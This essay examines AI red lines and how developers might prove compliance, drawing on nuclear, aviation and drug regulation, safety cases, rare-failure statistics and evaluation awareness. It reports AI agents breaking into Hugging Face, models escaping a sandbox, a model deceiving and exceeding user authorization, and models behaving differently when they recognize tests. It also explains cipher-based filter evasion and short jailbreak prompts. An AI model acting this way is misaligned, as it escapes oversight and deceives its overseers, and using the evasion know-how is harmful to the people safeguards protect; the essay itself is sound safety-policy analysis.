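The line against helping with weapons is harder to draw because it applies to information. Biology textbooks explain how viruses enter cells, and banning that explanation would be absurd. The line exists to stop an AI from providing a complete protocol for making a dangerous pathogen, with quantities and remedies for common failures. Most of the difficult requests fall between these two.

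The World Economic Forum article concedes that the line is hard to define, because what counts as effective advice depends on the user's intent and background knowledge. A hint that is useless to a beginner may solve an expert's last problem. The Beijing scientists instead drew the line at systems that would "substantially increase" people's ability to design weapons of mass destruction. Testing for that requires comparing what people can do with and without the system, so examining a single reply isn't enough.

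The Future Society's report on its December 2025 meeting in London describes uplift studies, which could supply the comparison. In these studies, researchers compare people working alone, people working with an AI system, and the system working by itself. Participants at the meeting suggested using them to measure manipulation, and the same design would suit weapons. An uplift study could quantify "substantially", but it would assess a system as a whole, so an engineer would still need another test to judge a particular conversation.

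Participants at the same meeting also discussed a much more mechanical rule, under which guardrails would stop AI systems from generating biochemical formulas, molecular structures or protein sequences that could be used to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A program could detect formulas and sequences fairly easily, but the phrase "could be used" is so broad that the rule as it stands would block a great deal of ordinary chemistry and medicine. Chlorine has served as a chemical weapon, but it also disinfects drinking water, and vaccine researchers work with the proteins of dangerous viruses every day. The report presents the rule as an idea that gathered support, without claiming consensus.

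The OECD.AI post's ban is narrower because it covers only detailed, actionable help given to an unauthorized user. "Detailed" and "actionable" distinguish a protocol from textbook material, and "unauthorized" allows for help to authorized professionals.

A user can still try to get around this wording by splitting the task. Suppose a harmful protocol has twenty steps, each with a legitimate use in some laboratory, and the user asks about one step at a time. A test that examines each answer separately will pass all twenty, because a student might need any of them. If the test were strict enough to flag one of the answers, it would also flag that answer when a student asked for it.

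A test on the whole conversation can do better, because it can flag the combination. In the step-by-step formula of *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle*, the situation *s* would have to include everything the system had already told that user. But the user might open twenty accounts, or ask models from several companies. No developer would then have a record of the whole exchange, and arguably no single system would have given actionable help. The red line would still make things harder for a beginner, who does not know which twenty questions to ask, although another model might suggest them.

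### Why power-seeking resists definition

The Beijing statement also says that no AI system should take actions "to unduly increase its power and influence". Many researchers fear this behavior more than any other on the list, and it is the hardest to test for. The OECD.AI post asks whether such behavior would include a persuasive answer, or an agent's effort to get more computing power for a user's harmless task.

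The post's candidate definition is an action that leaves the system with a "substantially greater capability to achieve goals in future". Dropping the word "unduly" is an improvement, but the definition covers far too much. An agent can achieve more after it installs a software package, saves notes for the next day or asks its user for access to a calendar. The definition also misses gradual accumulation, in which no single step is substantial.

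*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (2025) uses a definition based on permission, the "unauthorized expansion of its capabilities, resources, or control" beyond the setting the system was designed for. The researchers had a language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, use this definition to label actions in written moral dilemmas. The definition can work there because each short dilemma supplies the relevant facts. A general-purpose agent at work, however, has no narrow designed setting to compare its behavior with, and its user may never have thought about which resources it should acquire.

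The OECD.AI post's other suggestion, a list of special cases, is more promising. Participants at The Future Society's meeting proposed some entries, such as denying advanced models direct access to the hardware that runs them and to large financial or cloud computing services. An engineer can check whether an agent opened a cloud account. But the participants also expected that a capable model might persuade a person to open the account for it. To cover that, the list would also have to forbid acting through people.

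Self-improvement, which the Beijing statement treats together with replication, raises a similar problem of degree. Developers already use AI systems to help build the next ones, and participants at the meeting thought any limit would look arbitrary. Companies have still written numerical limits. *AI Red Lines: A Research Agenda* (Segerie, 2025) quotes one from OpenAI, which a model crosses if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and sustains that pace for several months. This limit is precise, but it may be late to intervene after several months of such progress. OpenAI's alternative criterion, a "superhuman research scientist agent", would give earlier warning but is much vaguer.

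A rule can work well even if its threshold is arbitrary. A speed limit works because everyone knows what it is, although driving doesn't suddenly become dangerous at that exact speed. Regulators can't set a similar limit on power-seeking because there is no quantity to measure it by.

### Context and dual use

These cases all support the objection that a precise red line will either forbid too much or be easy to get around, because whether an act is harmful depends on its context and much of the knowledge involved is dual use.

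An exchange between readers of a newsletter by Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a signatory of the Global Call, illustrates the objection. One reader proposed that no agent in a critical situation should act on a decision without human supervision, and was sure that lawyers could word this precisely. Another asked about self-driving cars, which make serious decisions almost continuously. The first reader then conceded that the cars might be justified if they had fewer serious accidents than human drivers, and that laws cannot be one-line rules.

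The objection is correct about tests based only on what a system did. If a hired security tester and a criminal intruder produce the same record, any such test must give both the same verdict, and one verdict will be wrong. The test also needs to include whether the action was authorized. For intrusion, a signed list of the machines the tester may attack provides that information. For weapons help, verified access could provide it. A laboratory would confirm that a biologist works there, and the system would answer her questions about dangerous pathogens while refusing the same questions from strangers.

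Verified access has drawbacks. A credential shows who someone is but not what they intend, it can be stolen, and researchers without an institution may find it hard to get one. Verification also creates a new way to cause a violation, by deceiving the system about who is asking. Still, it makes the rule depend on the user's documents instead of their motives, which no engineer can test.

Another reply is to list special cases. *PRISM Risk Signal Framework* (2026) argues that such lists can never be complete, because a rule against, say, instructions for making controlled drugs needs an entry for every dangerous output, wording and context. New entries are added only after something has gone wrong. The paper would instead define red lines by the patterns of reasoning that lead to dangerous outputs. The criticism of lists is strong against red lines on what a system tells people, but weaker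 against those on what a system does, because a rule against starting a copy on an unapproved server need not list the ways of doing it. Red lines based on reasoning would also require a regulator to establish how a black-box system reasons, which is harder than checking where its copies are running.

Lists also need updating, and Segerie wants laws that let officials revise the technical details as the science changes. He warns that some red lines could do net harm. OpenAI was once afraid to release GPT-2, an early language model, and he thinks a ban on models at the level of its successor, GPT-3, would probably have been a mistake. Updates help correct such mistakes, but a developer who has proved compliance with one version of a list may have to start again when the list changes.

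In reply, Russell proposed using two kinds of definition. A program that detects violations must apply an exact definition, which he accepted may cover only some of the behavior a reasonable person would call a violation. A human regulator can apply the "reasonable person" standard, as courts often do. He suggested that a second AI system might approximate that standard, though the developer would then have to show that that system's judgments were reliable too.

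A law could use both kinds of definition. Developers would prove before release that a system will not engage in a core set of exactly defined behaviors, such as running copies of itself on unapproved servers or entering machines outside a signed list. A regulator could still withdraw a system for conduct outside that set that any reasonable person would recognize as a break-in. The developer would know exactly what it had to prove, and someone who found a loophole in the wording could not rely on it for long.

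## What it means for developers to prove compliance

Even when a prohibition is well defined, the evidence may not settle whether a system complies. Suppose a developer gives an agent a few thousand chances to break into a computer without permission. The agent never takes one, but the developer cannot explain why. The developer could release this agent if the regulator carried the burden of proof, but not under Russell's rule. The two rules differ only when the evidence is unclear, as it usually is with a black box.

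The burden of proof also affects how much evidence anyone collects. If only proof of danger can stop a release, a developer has little reason to look hard for danger, since a test it never runs cannot count against it. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton, Russell and colleagues, *Science*, 2024) gives two further reasons for putting the burden on developers. Existing tests could easily miss problems, and governments might not build up the expertise to find those problems themselves. The paper also argues that people who disagree about how powerful AI will become could still accept the rule, because it is easier to show that a system is harmless when it can do little.

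The rule also keeps some harmless systems off the market. Companies sometimes accept this drawback voluntarily. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment" (evidence that a model acts as its developer intends), according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). OpenAI did not wait for proof that the run would be dangerous.

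Placing the burden of proof on developers means that they must supply the evidence, but it does not establish how much evidence is enough. Three of the industries that advocates of red lines cite as models set different standards for this.

### Reactors, aircraft and medicines

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses US reactors, measures their risk partly by core damage frequency, the expected number of accidents per year that damage a reactor's core. Analysts first list the events that could start an accident, such as a pipe break, and estimate how often each happens. They then use an event tree to trace the ways the plant could respond to each event. For every safety system in the event tree, they use a fault tree to work backward from the system's failure to the combinations of broken parts that could cause it.

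The rest of the calculation is multiplication and addition. If a certain pipe breaks once in 1,000 years, and the emergency cooling then fails one time in 1,000, this sequence damages the core once in a million years. Adding the frequencies of all such sequences gives the total frequency of core damage.

*Affirmative safety* (2024), a paper on how AI developers might carry the burden of proof, gives the limit on that total as once in 10,000 years. It treats this as a requirement for reactor designs, though the NRC has used the figure mainly as a benchmark. Under the older licensing rules, such calculations mostly supplemented detailed design requirements, as Mondaq's *Navigating Nuclear* explains. They are central to the new Part 53 rules, which require applicants to demonstrate "an appropriate level of safety", according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors*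 (2026). Applicants also propose their own risk measures, so the regulator has to judge both the measures and the results.

A regulator can challenge the assumption that safety systems fail independently. At Fukushima in 2011, one tsunami disabled most of the backup generators and the electrical equipment they fed, and three reactors melted down. A regulator can also ask what the analysts left out. In an older critique, the Union of Concerned Scientists called the industry's results "overly optimistic", partly because they covered only the reactor core and ignored the spent fuel stored nearby.

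US and European aviation rules require a manufacturer to show that any system failure that would be catastrophic is "extremely improbable", which official guidance puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. Regulators derived this figure roughly from accident records, which suggested one serious accident per million flight hours, with about a tenth caused by aircraft systems. They wanted new designs to have no more than one such system-caused accident per ten million flight hours. They assumed that an aircraft has about a hundred possible catastrophic failures and divided that limit equally among them.

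A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so no manufacturer can demonstrate the figure by flying. Manufacturers instead calculate the probability of failure from the failure rates of parts. This method doesn't work for software, which does not wear out and repeats the same error whenever the same conditions arise. Aviation regulators therefore ask for evidence of how carefully the company specified, wrote and checked the software, and they ask for more evidence when an error could be catastrophic.

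The assumption that people will step in when equipment fails is open to challenge. Boeing assumed that pilots of its 737 MAX would quickly recognize and counter a system that wrongly pushed the nose down. In 2018 and 2019, two crews failed to regain control while dealing with several other alarms, and 346 people died. AI companies make a similar assumption when they rely on staff to answer alerts. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting a concern and expects its teams to pause the activity if they cannot rule out a serious violation within another 30 minutes. AI agents can take many actions in that time; those that broke into Hugging Face averaged more than 350 an hour.

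Drug companies rely on trials. By convention, these are designed to have at most a 5 percent chance of finding a difference between the drug and a placebo when none exists. Trials also put an upper limit on how common an unseen side effect could be. If a fraction *p* of patients get a side effect, the chance that none of *n* patients gets it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. International guidelines suggest that about 1,500 people should take a drug intended for long-term use before approval. If none of them gets a particular side effect, the company can say with 95 percent confidence that it affects fewer than one patient in 500.

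This holds only if the people in the trial resemble those who will take the drug later, and regulators often question that, because trials tend to exclude pregnant women and people with several illnesses. The equivalent question for an AI system is whether its testers tried what attackers will try. Medicine also differs from Russell's proposal in that a regulator may approve a cancer drug that damages the heart if it saves enough lives, whereas no benefit justifies crossing a behavioral red line.

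### A fault tree for an AI service

The nuclear method can be applied to a chatbot. Suppose a company wants to show that its service will not give users detailed help with a biological weapon. A harmful request has to get past three barriers. The model's own refusal fails for 1 request in 1,000, a filter on inputs fails for 1 in 100, and a monitor on outputs fails for 1 in 100. (These numbers are invented.) If the barriers fail independently, the probability that a request gets past all three is

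1/1,000 × 1/100 × 1/100 = 1/10,000,000.

The barriers may share a weakness, however. A user might write the request in a cipher that the model can read but neither filter can. Suppose that 1 in 100 of the requests that beat the refusal also beat both filters by the same trick. The probability is then about

1/1,000 × 1/100 = 1/100,000.

The independent failures add another 1 in 10 million, which makes almost no difference. At a million harmful requests a year, the first calculation predicts one success every ten years and the second predicts ten every year.

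Making the output monitor ten times better at catching ordinary failures would barely change the second result, because the cipher would still get past it. A barrier that fails for a different reason, such as a check on whether the user works at an approved laboratory, would help more. A regulator should therefore ask for the joint failure rate, which the company can measure by sending the requests that get past one barrier to the others.

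The calculation also treats harmful requests as if they arrived at random. Reactor analysts can mostly treat failures as accidents and leave sabotage to separate security rules, but for an AI service deliberate attack is the main concern. Someone who discovers the cipher will use it again and may publish it. Almost every harmful request might then succeed until the company fixed the flaw, and the earlier average would be useless.

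### What "prove" can mean

The strictest sense of "prove" is mathematical proof. The developer formally describes the system and the prohibited behavior, then shows by logic that the behavior cannot occur for any input. Russell told the Senate in 2023 that he preferred approaches offering guarantees of this kind. *Affirmative safety* found few examples of them for the most advanced systems. The most common research problem in the area, certified robustness, means proving that a small change to a model's input will not change its output. That is far from proving that an agent will never break into a computer. Proof is more realistic for ordinary software around the model, such as the program that limits an agent to a fixed list of machines. Even then, the proof holds only if the formal description matches the real system.

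"Prove" can also mean establishing a numerical bound with a stated confidence, as drug trials do for side effects. A developer might claim, with 95 percent confidence, that fewer than 1 in 100,000 harmful requests succeed. The 1 in 100,000 is the limit on the failure rate, and the 95 percent describes how reliable the method behind that limit is. Under the 3/*n* rule, the claim would require about 300,000 test requests, none of which succeed. Those requests would also have to resemble real attacks, which is one reason general-purpose models are so difficult to test.

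The third sense is a safety case. It can contain mathematical proofs, numerical bounds, and evidence that nobody knows how to quantify, such as an account of how the company trains its staff.

Which of these meanings a law uses affects whether the demand sounds reasonable. In a November 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that "we can never reduce risks to precisely zero" (quoted in Stanton, 2026, *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*). This would be a strong objection to a law that required mathematical proof about the whole system, but it does not apply to a law that sets a numerical bound on risk. Regulators of reactors, aircraft and medicines do not require zero risk either. The prohibition itself can still be absolute, so that a system crossing the line after release violates it, however small a probability its developer had calculated.

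*AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* combines the second and third meanings by calling for both quantitative statements of compliance made with high confidence and a "rigorous safety case". It adds that statistical error bounds alone are not enough because people deliberately search for jailbreaks, so the system has to behave well for essentially all human inputs.

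### The parts of a safety case

Safety cases spread through industries such as energy, petrochemicals and transportation after accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s. Until then, companies had mostly shown safety by following design rules, and critics thought this discouraged them from examining the whole system. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024), in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, adapted the method to the most advanced AI models. They described four parts:

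- objectives, which state what counts as safe enough;
- arguments that the system meets the objectives;
- evidence for the arguments;
- scope, meaning the conditions under which the argument holds.

A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, because its reader starts by assuming that the system is unsafe. The developer writes the case, someone else reviews it, and a board or regulator decides. The developer has to follow the rules and also explain why following them makes the system safe. Buhl and colleagues sketched an example in which the objective was to keep the probability of the system causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million per year. The case allowed for a year of expected improvement in the tools and prompts people use with the model, after which the developer would need a new case.

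*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) sets out a procedure for building a safety case. The developer describes everything it plans to release and names the outcomes it must prevent, such as a model's parameters leaving the server. It justifies its assumptions about the deployment setting, then divides the system into subsystems. It assesses the danger from each subsystem alone, then from subsystems acting together, because agents that are harmless individually may do damage in combination.

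"Safety Cases: How to Justify the Safety of Advanced AI Systems" sorts the arguments that a system is safe into four kinds. An inability argument is that the system could not cause the harm even without restrictions. To support it, testers train the system on tasks that someone would need to master to cause the harm, and show that it still fails. A control argument is that monitoring and other barriers would stop the system from causing the harm even if it were capable of it. A trustworthiness argument is that the system could cause the harm but reliably will not. In a deference argument, the developer relies on the judgment of another AI system that has already been shown to be trustworthy.

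Clymer and colleagues expected developers to begin with inability and move down this list as models improved. By 2026, the inability argument was largely unavailable for break-ins, so a developer facing that red line would need to argue control or trustworthiness. Control is easier to show while the model runs on the developer's own computers. Trustworthiness fits Russell's proposal most closely, because it concerns what the system does when it could do otherwise. But the strongest trustworthiness arguments depended on research that nobody had completed. The developer would have to rule out, for example, that a model was behaving well only until it had a good opportunity to misbehave.

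*Affirmative safety* proposed that regulators could ask for evidence about a model's internals and training, as well as records of its outputs. In one suggested test, a developer receives several models that give identical answers. Some follow instructions consistently, while others ignore them when they infer that nobody is paying attention. The developer has to tell them apart using only its tools for examining their internals. Failing would show that the tools cannot support a claim about a model's honesty, though passing would not prove that a new model is honest. The paper also proposed that regulators examine a company's information security, safety culture and emergency plans.

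None of these papers established what level of risk is acceptable. Clymer and colleagues gave 0.1 percent as an example of an acceptable chance of catastrophe over the period a system is in use. If that period were a year, this would be 10,000 times the limit in the sketch by Buhl and colleagues, although the two definitions of catastrophe differ somewhat. *Affirmative safety* suggested 1 in 100,000 for biological weapons and for loss of control, without saying whether this applied to each system or each year. All three offered their figures only as illustrations. Under a law, a regulator would have to choose a figure and specify what it applies to, such as each system or each year.

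A safety case can also give false confidence. The people who write it want to release the product, and reviewers may not notice a danger that the document never mentions. Clymer and colleagues pointed to the British inquiry into the loss of a Royal Air Force Nimrod aircraft, which caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing 14 people. The inquiry's author wanted to replace safety cases with "risk cases" that focus on finding potential failures. Clymer and colleagues recommended using both, with independent experts arguing that the system is dangerous and the regulator hearing each side as in a trial. This seems worth the expense when the developer has all the inside knowledge. Buhl and colleagues noted that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work, though most practitioners consider them effective.

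### Company practice by late 2026

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, March 2026) still described the debate about safety cases for advanced AI as nascent. On September 29, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, guidelines for reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the guidelines recommend isolated test environments, live monitoring that can pause a training run, and tamper-proof storage for records of agents' actions. The guidelines also call for developers to track whether a model recognizes that it is being tested, and to set levels at which such awareness would block further progress.

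The guidelines do not cover the use of a finished model, inside or outside the company, so they are not evidence for release. OpenAI called safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledged that they were hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, was unsure the plan would be enough but thought carrying it out fully would put the company far ahead of current practice.

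By November, OpenAI had gone further. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) announced that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use, and again before public release. The company had also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, a model that showed more deception than its predecessor in tests and sometimes went beyond what users had authorized. The reviewers work for the company, although a committee of its parent foundation's board may oversee their decisions. Under Russell's proposal, the same evidence would go to a regulator with no stake in the release.

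There was also no common standard for judging evidence of compliance. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* reported in September that OpenAI had called for international standards with "shared definitions of high-quality evidence". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned to set up a standards body by early 2027.

Legislative proposals were moving toward putting more of the burden of proof on developers. The draft bill that Anthropic circulated earlier in the autumn let the government block a model only after finding an imminent danger. Amodei's outline of November 30 kept a government power to block models deemed unsafe, but added safety thresholds that companies would have to meet before advancing their models further, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*. Whether this shifts the burden depends on what happens when a test is inconclusive. A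 developer required to meet a threshold would then have to stop, but the government's power to block unsafe models might not stop it.

### When nobody knows how a system fails

An engineer could object that the comparison with reactors doesn't hold, because no one understands how language models fail as well as engineers understand how reactors do. Physicists know how heat moves through a core, and engineers know roughly how often a pump breaks, so they can build a fault tree and defend its numbers. A language model's refusal to answer a question does not depend on a few parts with known failure rates, and the next model may fail in ways that this one did not. A regulator who demanded a failure probability would probably get one, but it might mean very little.

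Amodei made a related point in June 2026. He said that in 2023 and 2024, when Russell first presented his proposal, it was unclear what form the most serious risks would take or how best to test for them, so rules written in advance risked being ineffective.

Russell replies that the public's needs determine the required level of safety, regardless of what developers can show. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* makes the comparison with nuclear power, where an operator must demonstrate an extremely low probability of failure before running a plant, even if it does not yet know how to design one that reliable. Likewise, humanity should not have to accept a substantial risk of extinction just because developers do not understand what they are building.

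If nobody can tell how a system will fail, that is a reason for more caution about releasing it. This reply answers the complaint that the requirement is unfair, but it does not give the regulator a way to tell a sound safety case from a bad one. If neither side has a trustworthy model of how the system will fail, the regulator can either refuse every case, which Russell would accept, or approve cases based on calculations that no one can check.

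The history of the other industries gives some support to each side. The United States licensed commercial reactors for well over a decade before anyone completed a full probabilistic study of one, in 1975. Regulators relied on detailed design requirements, wide safety margins and several layers of protection. Applicants carried the burden of proof but did not have to calculate an accident frequency. Aviation regulators still accept evidence without a failure rate for software. So an AI developer might be able to meet the burden without a complete theory of language models, provided the regulator could specify designs and practices that experience had shown to be safe. Reactor designers could base those choices on well-understood physics, but Russell told the Senate in 2023 that AI had no design of that kind to prescribe.

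A developer can avoid part of the problem by making a claim about the model's surroundings instead of the model itself, as with the agent limited to a fixed list of machines. Engineers understand network connections and access permissions much better than they understand neural networks. But in July 2026, models escaped from an OpenAI sandbox that was supposed to provide this kind of assurance.

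## Why it is hard to show that a general-purpose model never does something

A developer that cannot rely on a sandbox has to show something about the model itself, namely that, in the notation of the yes-or-no test, *T*(*r*) = 0 for every run *r* that the system could produce from any input. No number of clean runs proves this. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* says that developers of current language models probably cannot establish such a claim.

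The claim covers every run as well as every input because the same prompt can produce different replies. A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and ordinary software picks one at random according to those probabilities. Even the smallest probabilities are above zero, so unless the software discards unlikely tokens, a model could in principle write any text, including working attack code, and the strict claim is false. A regulator would therefore need either a numerical limit on the probability of a violation or a barrier outside the model.

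### More inputs than anyone can try

Suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, or 10⁵. The number of possible prompts that are 1,000 tokens long, which is about two pages of English, is

(10⁵)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 10⁵⁰⁰⁰.

Most possible prompts are gibberish, but leaving those out does not make the rest few enough to test. If only ten tokens made sense at each point in a 1,000-token prompt, there would still be 10¹⁰⁰⁰ prompts, compared with roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe.

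Engineers can sometimes prove that a program is correct even when it has too many possible inputs to test. For example, a program that adds two 20-digit numbers has about 10⁴⁰ possible inputs, but it handles every digit with the same short rule, so an engineer can read the code and prove that it always adds correctly. Someone who could only type in numbers and read the answers would have to try every pair to be sure.

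*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) argues that a verifier that can only query a language model, and must never wrongly certify it, has to try every input in the worst case. Checking a claim about all inputs becomes practical only if the inputs have a structure the verifier can describe compactly. For a large language model, nobody has found a short rule that explains why it refuses a request, so developers mostly test a sample of prompts.

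### What a million clean tests show

The 3/*n* rule that drug companies use for unseen side effects, which statisticians call the rule of three, also applies to *n* queries that a tester draws at random from the same mix that users will send. If *p* is the fraction of queries on which the model crosses the line, the rule comes from setting the chance of a clean record to 5 percent:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

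Taking natural logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

A million tests without a violation show, with 95 percent confidence, that the model fails on fewer than 3 queries in a million. A service that answers a billion queries a day could still produce up to 3,000 violations a day.

| Clean tests | Upper limit on failure rate | Violations not ruled out at a billion queries a day |
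|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3 million a day |
| 1 million | 3 in 1 million | 3,000 a day |
| 1 billion | 3 in 1 billion | 3 a day |
| 1.1 trillion | 1 in 365 billion | 1 a year |

The last row is calculated from a target of less than one expected violation a year. The service answers 365 billion queries a year, so the failure rate must be below 1 in 365 billion. Showing this takes three times that many clean tests, or about 1.1 trillion, which is as many queries as the service answers in three years. Actual test sets are much closer in size to the first row. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that they typically contain hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day.

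These figures are upper limits, and the true number of violations might be zero, but a record with no violations cannot show whether it is. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that a sample with no failures looks the same whether the failure probability is 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻²⁰. Over a trillion queries, the higher rate would produce about a hundred violations and the lower one almost certainly none.

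The calculation applies when the clean record is the only evidence. A developer with a sound inability argument would not need a trillion tests.

### Forecasting failures too rare to see

When a test finds no failures, testers can learn more by measuring how likely each query was to cause one. A query that the model refused during the test might still produce a violation once in 10,000 replies. Jones and colleagues call this chance the query's elicitation probability. For specific harmful answers, they could calculate it from the model's token probabilities without waiting for a failure.

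*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* reports that the highest elicitation probabilities rise predictably as the number of queries grows. A query's elicitation probability is the chance that it produces a given behavior. Let *Q*(*n*) be the elicitation probability that only one query in *n* exceeds. In many of the paper's experiments, −ln *Q*(*n*) followed a power law, so each tenfold increase in *n* multiplied −ln *Q*(*n*) by roughly the same fraction.

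Suppose one query in 100 has an elicitation probability (the chance that a single reply is a violation) above one in a million, and one query in 1,000 has one above one in 10,000. (These numbers are invented.) If *Q* is the threshold probability, −ln *Q* is 13.8 in the first case and 9.2 in the second, so it falls by a third when the queries are ten times rarer. If that pattern continues, −ln *Q* is 6.1 for one query in 10,000 and 4.1 for one in 100,000, which means elicitation probabilities of about 1 in 460 and 1 in 60. A test of 1,000 queries, with one reply to each, would probably find no violations, but the worst of 100,000 queries would produce one in about every 60 replies.

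Jones and colleagues fitted the pattern to the ten highest values in each test. They tested the method on requests for instructions on making dangerous chemical and biological substances. Forecasts of the risk from 90,000 queries, based on 900, were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86 percent of the time. Across a wider range of test sizes, forecasts of the worst query's elicitation probability were that close 72 percent of the time. These forecasts were too low in 34 percent of cases, compared with 72 percent for a simpler statistical method.

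A forecast that is too low a third of the time can warn a developer of a problem, but a low forecast is only weak evidence that there isn't one. The researchers also checked their forecasts only for deployments up to a thousand times larger than the test. Going from 1,000 test queries to a billion is a millionfold extrapolation, which they expected to work but lacked the resources to check.

Another group of methods estimates a very small probability by breaking it into larger ones. A one-in-a-billion event can be treated as nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance. The tester starts with a random sample, keeps the 10% closest to the event, generates variations on those cases, and repeats the process, multiplying the fractions at the end. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) applied this idea to activations, the numbers a network calculates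 internally as it processes text.

One study estimated the probabilities of model outputs so rare, between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, that ordinary sampling is impractical. But its models had only one, two or four layers, and it estimated only how often a model's top choice for the next token would be one particular token. A break-in by an agent involves a long series of choices, and many different series could lead to one.

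Some estimates in the comparison were also wrong in ways that could mislead a regulator. Methods that searched for prompts that cause the event often found none and estimated its probability as zero, although it was higher. Another method tended to overestimate the smallest probabilities. Parulekar and Liu thought overestimates might be preferable in an audit for catastrophic risks, where missing a real failure is worse than a false alarm.

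A tester may also want examples of a rare violation, to see what triggers it. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compared ways of training a model to generate such examples. None of the earlier training methods beat a simple baseline, which collects real examples by sampling repeatedly and then trains the model on them. This baseline is hard to use for a violation that happens once in a billion replies, because collecting even a few examples would take billions of samples on average.

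### Inputs chosen to cause a failure

All of these calculations assume that test queries resemble the queries people will send later, but attackers search for queries that make the model fail. Suppose only one prompt in a trillion gets past a model's guardrails, but that prompt works every time. A million random tests would almost certainly miss it. An attacker who finds it will see a failure rate of 100 percent when using it, as will anyone they share it with.

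A low failure rate per reply gives little protection against someone who keeps asking. Jones and colleagues found that queries that usually led to refusals could still sometimes produce useful instructions. The overall risk could be high even when no single query was likely to elicit them. If a request succeeds once in 1,000 replies, the chance of at least one success in 3,000 replies is 95 percent. The study tested Claude models from 2024, and newer guardrails may be much better, but the same arithmetic holds for any model whose replies vary at random. The study's forecasts also did not cover attackers who adapt their requests to the model's replies.

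Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, proved a theorem about what a prompt can do. They described a model as a mixture of two components, one ill-behaved and one well-behaved:

*P* = *αP*₋ + (1 − *α*)*P*₊.

Here *α* is the weight of the ill-behaved component *P*₋ before anyone enters a prompt. Training a model to refuse makes *α* smaller. A prompt changes the weights, because the model continues a text in the manner that best fits what it has read so far. The theorem states that if *α* is above zero, some prompt makes the whole model behave almost as badly as *P*₋. A prompt of this many sentences is enough:

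(1/*β*)(ln(1/*α*) + ln(1/*ε*) + ln 4).

*β* measures how easily one can distinguish the two components using a sentence of their text, and *ε* is how far the model's average behavior, on a scale from −1 to 1, may remain from that of *P*₋.

This result is troubling because the number of sentences an attacker needs grows only with the logarithm of 1/*α*. With *β* = 5 and *ε* = 0.1, the formula gives about five sentences if *α* is one in a billion. If further training makes *α* a thousand times smaller, it gives a little over six. So a developer could make a behavior a thousand times rarer in ordinary use, and an attacker would need to write only one or two more sentences.

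The theorem depends on conditions that a real model may not meet. The ill-behaved component has to stay ill-behaved after every prompt, and its text has to stay distinguishable from the other component's. Nobody can extract the two components from an actual model, so Wolf and colleagues used a specially trained model as a stand-in for the ill-behaved one. In their experiment with Llama 2 13B chat, a small open-weight model, prompts of about three sentences were enough to change its behavior, roughly as the theory predicted. But they tested only a personality trait, agreeableness, and not hacking or self-replication.

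The theorem does not apply if training has completely removed a behavior, since *α* is then zero. It also concerns only the model's own output, so a separate program that blocks network connections would still work. Wolf and colleagues noted that a limit on prompt length could also, in theory, act as a guardrail. But the theorem does mean that a developer cannot infer from a behavior's extreme rarity that nobody can elicit it.

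### When a model recognizes a test

Testing also assumes that a model behaves the same way in tests as in use. A model that behaved well only when it recognized a test could pass any number of tests and still cross a red line in use.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models records of conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a measure where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and in each of three companies' model families, the newest model scored highest. These results show that the models can tell the difference when asked, but not how often they consider the question unprompted or whether they act on the answer.

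There is some evidence that models behave differently when they recognize that they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers added or removed remarks about being tested in a model's written reasoning, which changed how often the model took covert actions. Developers often look for such remarks to judge how serious the problem is. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found an extremely low rate of these remarks, but treats it as a lower bound because a model may recognize a test without writing that down.

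More tests of the same kind would not solve this problem, but tests that are harder to tell from real use would help. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network, might help too. Li and colleagues describe earlier work in which researchers trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. The probes could detect whether the model was processing a test. When other researchers strengthened or suppressed these kinds of activations, safety-relevant behavior changed. A developer could therefore test a model while suppressing its recognition of the test.

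This makes the test more informative, but it is not proof. A probe detects the pattern it was trained to detect, and a model might represent the same information in another way, so the model may still recognize the test when the probe finds nothing.

### A different system after release

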